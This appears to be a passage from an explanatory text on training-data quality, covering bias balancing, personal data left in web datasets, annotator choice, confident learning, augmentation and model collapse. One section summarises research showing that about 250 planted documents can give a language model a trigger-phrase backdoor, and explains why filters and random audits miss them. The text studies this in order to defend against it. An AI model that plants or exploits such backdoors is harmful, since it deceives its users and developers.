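The team trained more than 150 versions of CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions, on a billion pairs each. In some runs they switched between the original data and a balanced version partway through. Representation bias depended mostly on the data used last. Using balanced data for only the final 10% of training largely corrected the model's tendency to favour "man" over "woman" as a description of photographs in general. Association bias fell gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether that data came first or last. A short round of fine-tuning on balanced data can therefore correct most representation bias, but it reduces association bias only slightly.

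Indirect links make association bias harder to remove. Even if the data include as many female pilots as male ones, a model may still link pilots with men because it connects cockpits with machines, and machines with men. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also tried balancing these related concepts. This reduced representation bias further but made association bias worse, probably because no selection of the data could satisfy all the constraints at once. Balancing also tended to make the models better at classifying images but worse at finding the right caption, although cleaner data and a newer model design seemed to offset the loss.

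### Personal data that filters miss

CommonPool is a collection of 12.8 billion image addresses and captions. Its compilers discarded images and captions that software flagged as sexual or toxic, and its download tool blurs detected faces by default. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined a random 0.1% of the collection to see what remained after these safety steps.

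Researchers found credit cards, passports, driving licences and social security numbers in a sample of images collected from the web. They also searched the images for words such as "résumé", which produced 3,634 images they could download. They narrowed these by hand to 805 legible documents that did not look fake. They matched 168 to real people by finding an online profile or news story that agreed with the document on at least three details. Scaling up from the sample suggests that the full collection contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such résumés, and the search certainly missed some. Some of the documents gave a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

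The face detector had a recall of about 91% in the compilers' own test, but Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed faces in at least 100 million images. Users can also switch the blurring off, and anyone can use the file that lists the areas to blur to locate the faces.

Better software for detecting personal data would help. The tool the researchers used mistook so many random strings of digits for identity numbers that they had to check its results by eye, which would be impossible for 12.8 billion images.

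Correcting a dataset after release is even harder. In December 2023, LAION withdrew LAION-5B, CommonPool's predecessor, after the researcher David Thiel found child sexual abuse material among the images it linked to. LAION released a new version in August 2024 without the links to material that he and others had detected, but links to any undetected material would remain. The withdrawal did not affect copies already downloaded, or models such as Stable Diffusion that were already trained on parts of the dataset.

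### Why a tiny share of poisoned data matters

The poisoned documents a filter must catch may be extremely rare. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. At every size, 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor, so that the model wrote gibberish when a prompt contained a certain phrase but behaved normally otherwise. One hundred were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

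The new result means that a larger corpus does not protect against an attacker in the way earlier research implied. That research assumed an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be about 600 times as much text as the 250 documents contain.

It also undermines defences that aim to keep the proportion of bad data low. Suppose the documents in that corpus average 1,000 tokens, so there are 260 million of them. A filter that left only 0.001% of the corpus contaminated would still leave 2,600 bad documents, about ten times the 250 needed for the backdoor. An auditor who read 10,000 documents at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250. Defenders have to find nearly all the planted documents, however large the corpus. Provenance records help because someone who finds one planted document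 can trace and remove everything else from the same source.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, and 13 billion parameters is small for a current model. In a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor, so a lasting backdoor may require more poisoned examples.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filters can also keep a model from learning a particular subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data from which they had removed text related to biological weapons. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a technical blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining corpus. A milder version used a classifier to keep harmless flagged documents during the last phase of training. The researchers deliberately made both filters remove too much, because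 for this purpose leaving in a harmful document is worse than removing a harmless one.

On questions about related but less sensitive biology, the filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the others. The team observed no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred. This resistance matters most for models that anyone can download and retrain. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if a user put it in the prompt, so filtering gives little protection when a model can look the information up.

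Removing whole documents wastes harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering caused less loss of biology knowledge than document filtering. Token filtering also became more effective as models grew. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation, compared with about one-thirtieth for document filtering. Filtering worked well even with a poor classifier, provided the researchers set it to remove more text and trained the model for long enough.

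A model trained on less toxic text is less likely to produce toxic text, but can be harder to teach to respond properly to toxic requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that Maini and colleagues had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text. The filtering did not consistently make the models harder to retrain for harmful behaviour.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference depends on what the model has to learn. A laboratory procedure consists of precise facts found in relatively few documents, so a filter can remove most of its sources. A model can learn to insult people from ordinary language, because doing so takes no special knowledge. It may also need to have seen abuse to recognise and refuse it. If this is right, a broad blocklist is much easier to justify for dangerous biology than for offensive language, where it offers less protection and removes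 more of what some groups write.

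## Labelling and augmenting data

Toxicity classifiers learn from texts that people have labelled, so a filter's mistakes can begin with annotators who misread those texts.

### Choosing annotators

Li and colleagues want people who know the under-represented material to label it. One good reason is that outsiders tend to make the same mistakes, and a majority vote can't remove a mistake that most of the voters share. Suppose three people vote on whether the speaker in a recording makes a threat. If each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. But if a harmless phrase sounds threatening to anyone unused to the accent, each might be right only 40% of the time, and then the majority is right just 35.2% of the time.

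*Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of research on bias in speech systems, confirms that annotators are less accurate on accents they do not share. They also mistake valid dialect features for errors or unclear speech.

People outside a group can rate posts targeting it as more or less toxic than its members do. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared the two sets of ratings. Outsiders rated posts targeting Asian people as less toxic than Asian annotators did, but rated posts targeting Black people, women and LGBTQ+ people as more toxic than members of those groups did. By the groups' own standards, a filter trained on outsiders' ratings would miss some attacks on Asian people and remove too many posts about women. Shifting all the outsiders' ratings up or down would not fix both problems.

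Developers also need to test the annotators they hire, because belonging to a group does not make someone careful at labelling. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexist comments in Arabic, describes two such tests. Three native speakers labelled the comments in each dialect, using guidelines with examples from that dialect. On comments with known answers, their individual accuracy ranged from 95.3% to 100%. The researchers also showed them 96 comments a second time, and the annotators gave the same label as before 93.4% of the time on average.

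### Wrong labels and reasonable disagreement

A transcript that has "fifteen" where the speaker said "fifty" is an example of label noise, because it is wrong. If two native speakers both understand a joke but disagree about whether it is sexist, their disagreement is not label noise.

Researchers often measure agreement between two annotators with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

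κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two annotators agree. The chance level, p_e, is the share on which they would agree if each labelled at random in their usual proportions. Suppose two people each call 10% of comments sexist, and they agree on 90% of all comments. By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level.

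A low kappa between annotators can come from carelessness or from different views, and having them label some items twice can help to separate the two. The Arabic annotators' agreement with their own earlier labels had a mean kappa of 0.86. If they differed only through occasional slips, they would agree with each other about as often as with themselves. Much lower agreement between annotators would mean that they interpret the comments or the guidelines differently.

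A majority vote suits questions with a checkable answer, provided the annotators know the material. Where informed people consistently disagree, it is better to keep every label and relevant facts about who gave it. If two of five annotators call a comment sexist, a majority vote records it as not sexist, just as if all five had agreed. With all five labels, a developer can train a model to predict the share of readers who would object, and decide separately how many objections justify removing a comment. The developer can also check whether the two who objected were the only women in the group. The drawbacks are the cost of several labels per item and the need to protect annotators' personal details.

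### How confident learning finds label errors

When labels have a right answer, checking every item by hand is reliable but expensive. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) uses a model's predictions to estimate how many labels are wrong and identify likely errors.

1. Split the data into, say, four parts. Train a model on three of them and use it to predict the probability of each class for every item in the fourth. Repeat until each item has an *out-of-sample* prediction, meaning one from a model that never saw its label. Otherwise the model could memorise a wrong label and then agree with it.
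2. Set a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability the model gives that class on items that carry its label. This allows for models that are habitually more confident about some classes than others.
3. Count the items in a table, by their given label and by the class whose threshold they reach. If an item reaches several thresholds, use the most probable of those classes. If it reaches none, leave it out.
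4. Scale up each row of the table to match the number of items with that label. If C_ij is the count for label i and predicted class j, and n_i items carry label i, the scaled count is n_i × C_ij / Σ_k C_ik.

In an invented dataset of 1,000 items, annotators labelled 800 "safe" and 200 "harmful". The table shows the confident counts, with the rescaled counts after the arrows.

| Given label | Predicted safe | Predicted harmful | Items with this label |
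|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 600 → 750 | 40 → 50 | 800 |
| Harmful | 30 → 40 | 120 → 160 | 200 |

The "safe" row contains 640 confident counts, so each is multiplied by 800/640 = 1.25. The multiplier for the "harmful" row is 200/150, or about 1.33. The estimated number of wrong labels is 50 + 40 = 90, an error rate of 9%. There are 70 suspects among the confident counts, so the estimate includes 20 errors without locating them. An estimated 210 items are really harmful, and annotators labelled an estimated 50 of those, nearly a quarter, as safe.

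Northcutt and colleagues assume that the chance of a labelling error depends only on an item's true class. For this to hold, annotators would have to mislabel threats in unfamiliar slang no more often than threats in plain English.

### Where confident learning works and where it fails

In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested confident learning on several sets of labels for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Some sets came from human annotators. In others, the researchers introduced errors, either at random or by changing labels to a similar class, such as from truck to automobile.

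RVL-CDIP, a set of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories such as letters, memos and invoices, provides a harder test. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026), seven student volunteers spent about two years checking every page, and the project lead reviewed each label they rejected or doubted. They found 4,719 of the 40,000 test labels wrong or uncertain. Larson and Leach then ran confident learning on the same labels, using predictions from eleven models.

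| Labels | Actually wrong | Estimated wrong | Flags that were correct | Wrong labels found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one human label per image | 16.5% | 14.4% | 94% | about 82% |
| CIFAR-10, worst human labels | 39.4% | 34.3% | 93% | about 81% |
| CIFAR-10, random errors | 20.3% | 20.5% | 96% | about 97% |
| CIFAR-10, labels moved to a similar class | 20.1% | 17.4% | 77% | about 67% |
| RVL-CDIP test set | 11.8% | 2.0–6.0% | 40–57% | 10.5–22.8% |

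The CIFAR-10 value in the last column is derived from the other three. The 11.8% figure for RVL-CDIP is approximate, because the reviewers did not always agree. On a sample of 1,500 pages, their Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among more than two annotators, was 0.74. Even so, confident learning clearly missed most of the errors.

The method's success depends on how the labelling errors arise. If annotators mislabel 20% of every class in CIFAR-10 and scatter the errors evenly, a model that has learned these error rates perfectly gives each truck an 80% probability of the label "truck". The threshold for trucks is only 64%, so the method easily detects a mislabelled truck. If annotators instead call 40% of trucks "automobile" and never label anything else "truck", the model gives each truck a 60% probability. The threshold is also 60%, so even the slightest inaccuracy in a prediction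 can hide a mislabelled truck.

Many errors in RVL-CDIP depend on the page itself, which breaks the method's assumption. The dataset came without definitions of its categories, and some types of page consistently carry the wrong label. For example, some pages are placeholders for a missing image, and most of these are labelled as advertisements. All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels classified every placeholder in the test set as an advertisement, including the 11 with other labels. Out-of-sample predictions stop a model from memorising one wrong label, but the model can still learn a mistake repeated across the dataset. The most accurate of the eleven models found the smallest share of the errors, probably because it had learned these mistakes best.

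Confident learning was about as bad at finding errors even when one of the 16 categories was correct for the mislabelled page. Its poor results are therefore not explained by the many mislabelled pages that fit none of the categories, for which no model could have predicted a correct one.

Newer detectors help with some kinds of error. Li, Fan and colleagues' method is based on which parts of a trained network an example's label would change. It was much better than confident learning at finding labels that had been switched to a similar class, but they did not test it on RVL-CDIP, where entire types of page are mislabelled. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) found in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* that no detector was best in every setting.

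Deleting flagged items without checking them is risky, especially for rare groups. Models are often less confident about rare classes, so a detector may mistake unusual examples for mislabelled ones. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) shows this on a toy dataset where one class makes up 10% of the data and each class has five wrong labels. A standard detector gave its ten lowest trust scores to the rare class. Calibrating the model (adjusting its probabilities to match how often it is right) led the detector to flag examples from both classes. Confident learning's per-class thresholds also help with rare classes, but not with a rare accent whose recordings are spread across all the classes.

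Developers should therefore review by hand both the flagged items and a random sample of the rest. In an earlier study of RVL-CDIP's training set, Larson and Leach's team checked 1,000 pages per category and estimated that 9.8% of labels were wrong or had a valid alternative. The figure from the full review was 10.5%, so the sample estimate was much closer than confident learning's was on the test set.

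In the invented dataset, reviewers would check the 70 suspect items and perhaps 200 of the other 930. If ten of the 200 were wrong, they could estimate about 46 errors among the 930, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20 to 85. Rare groups again need their own sample.

### What wrong test labels do to comparisons

Errors in a test set can cause a model's wrong answers to count as correct. The best reported accuracy on RVL-CDIP is 98.8%, so that model's answers differed from about 480 of the 40,000 test labels. The reviewers found 1,166 test pages labelled with the wrong category, so at least 686 of the answers counted as correct must have been wrong.

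Random errors in test labels lower the scores of good models and shrink the differences between them but usually don't change their ranking, whereas systematic errors can. Larson and Leach compared a simple classifier that reads a page's text with one that uses image features from CLIP. On the original test labels, the text classifier led 88.9% to 87.5%. After they corrected the labels and removed pages that fit no category, the image classifier led 91.5% to 91.2%. They trained each classifier only once, so the new lead is too small to mean much, but the text classifier's advantage had disappeared. Papers on this benchmark have reported progress from differences much smaller than that original advantage, such as 0.19 points between two versions of the LayoutLM model.

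Correcting the training labels helped as well. On about 1,000 pages from other sources, it raised the image classifier's accuracy from 81.1% to 88.3%.

### Filling gaps with augmented data

Good labels help little when a group has very few examples, but augmentation can add more. A developer with 50 hours of speech in a rare accent can add copies with traffic noise, an echo or a slightly different speed, and keep the transcripts because the words have not changed. This prepares the model for noisy rooms, but it adds no new speakers or expressions. Developers also have to check that the label still fits, since turning a picture of a 6 upside down makes it a 9.

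For tables of data, a common method called SMOTE takes an example x from a rare class and a similar one x′ from the same class, and creates a new example between them:

x_new = x + λ(x′ − x), where λ is a random number between 0 and 1.

Some augmentation methods create new records by interpolating between real ones. From a 34-year-old who takes 10 mg of a drug and a 46-year-old who takes 20 mg, such a method could generate a 40-year-old who takes 15 mg, even if nobody prescribes that dose. *Representation Debiasing of Generated Data Involving Domain Experts* (2024) cites criticism that these methods add duplicates and outliers and shift the data away from the real distribution.

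Generative models can produce more varied synthetic data, but they have gaps too. A speech generator trained on few speakers of an accent may produce a stereotype of it, much like the companies' imitations of African American Language in C4. People who know the group can catch some of these failures. In *Explanatory Debiasing* (2025), domain experts checked generated records meant to fill gaps in a dataset. Thorough checking could increase their trust in the resulting system, though this does not mean the records were accurate. Some asked for software to highlight suspicious records.

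A model that labels new data repeats its own errors consistently. If a classifier misses harmful posts written in a certain slang, it will mislabel such posts however many it processes. Confident learning is worst at finding these errors, because a new model trained on the labels learns the same mistake. The test set should therefore consist of real examples from the rare group, labelled by people who know that group, even if much of the training data is synthetic.

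### Repeated training on model output

Synthetic text also enters training corpora unintentionally, because people publish models' output on the web. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues warned that this could degrade later models. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a new dataset, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated this. The models became steadily worse at predicting the original text.

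Rare content tends to disappear first when models are trained on generated data. If an expression occurs in one sentence in 10,000, a generated dataset of 10,000 sentences has about a 37% chance of omitting it, and a model trained only on that dataset would then have no examples of it. However, when the researchers kept 10% of the original data in each round of training, the models deteriorated only slightly.

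Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers do not normally throw away their old data. A simple case shows why this matters. Suppose each "model" only estimates an average, and the sampling error in one batch of data has variance v. If every model learns only from its predecessor's output, the errors add up to a variance of nv after n rounds. If each round instead adds a batch to everything collected so far, the nth batch is only 1/n of the data and adds just v/n². The total is

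v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) < (π²/6) × v ≈ 1.64v,

however many rounds there are. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a bound with the same factor for linear regression, and in experiments with text, images and molecules, keeping the old data also prevented collapse. But the argument assumes that every model trains on all the data so far, so the training set has to keep growing.

Developers with a fixed computing budget may have to train on a sample of their data. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Collapse or Thrive?* by drawing a fixed amount of data each round from a growing pool of real and synthetic material. Performance declined slowly, whereas it collapsed rapidly when synthetic data completely replaced the real data.

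The kind of synthetic text also matters. Kang and colleagues trained over 1,000 language models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same prediction error five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary text alone. Textbook-style material that a model had written from scratch was less useful, and mixtures containing it showed some of the deterioration that theories of collapse predict. Rephrased pages probably work better because they keep much of the information in the original, human-written page. The study's scale makes it the strongest of these experiments for judging current practice, but it covers only one round of generation.

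Together, these results suggest that models are unlikely to collapse suddenly if developers keep their original data and choose synthetic text carefully. A gradual loss of rare material is harder to rule out, because the experiments mostly measured average performance, which would hardly change if a dialect that makes up 0.01% of a corpus vanished. Developers also need provenance records that mark synthetic text to know which data to preserve.
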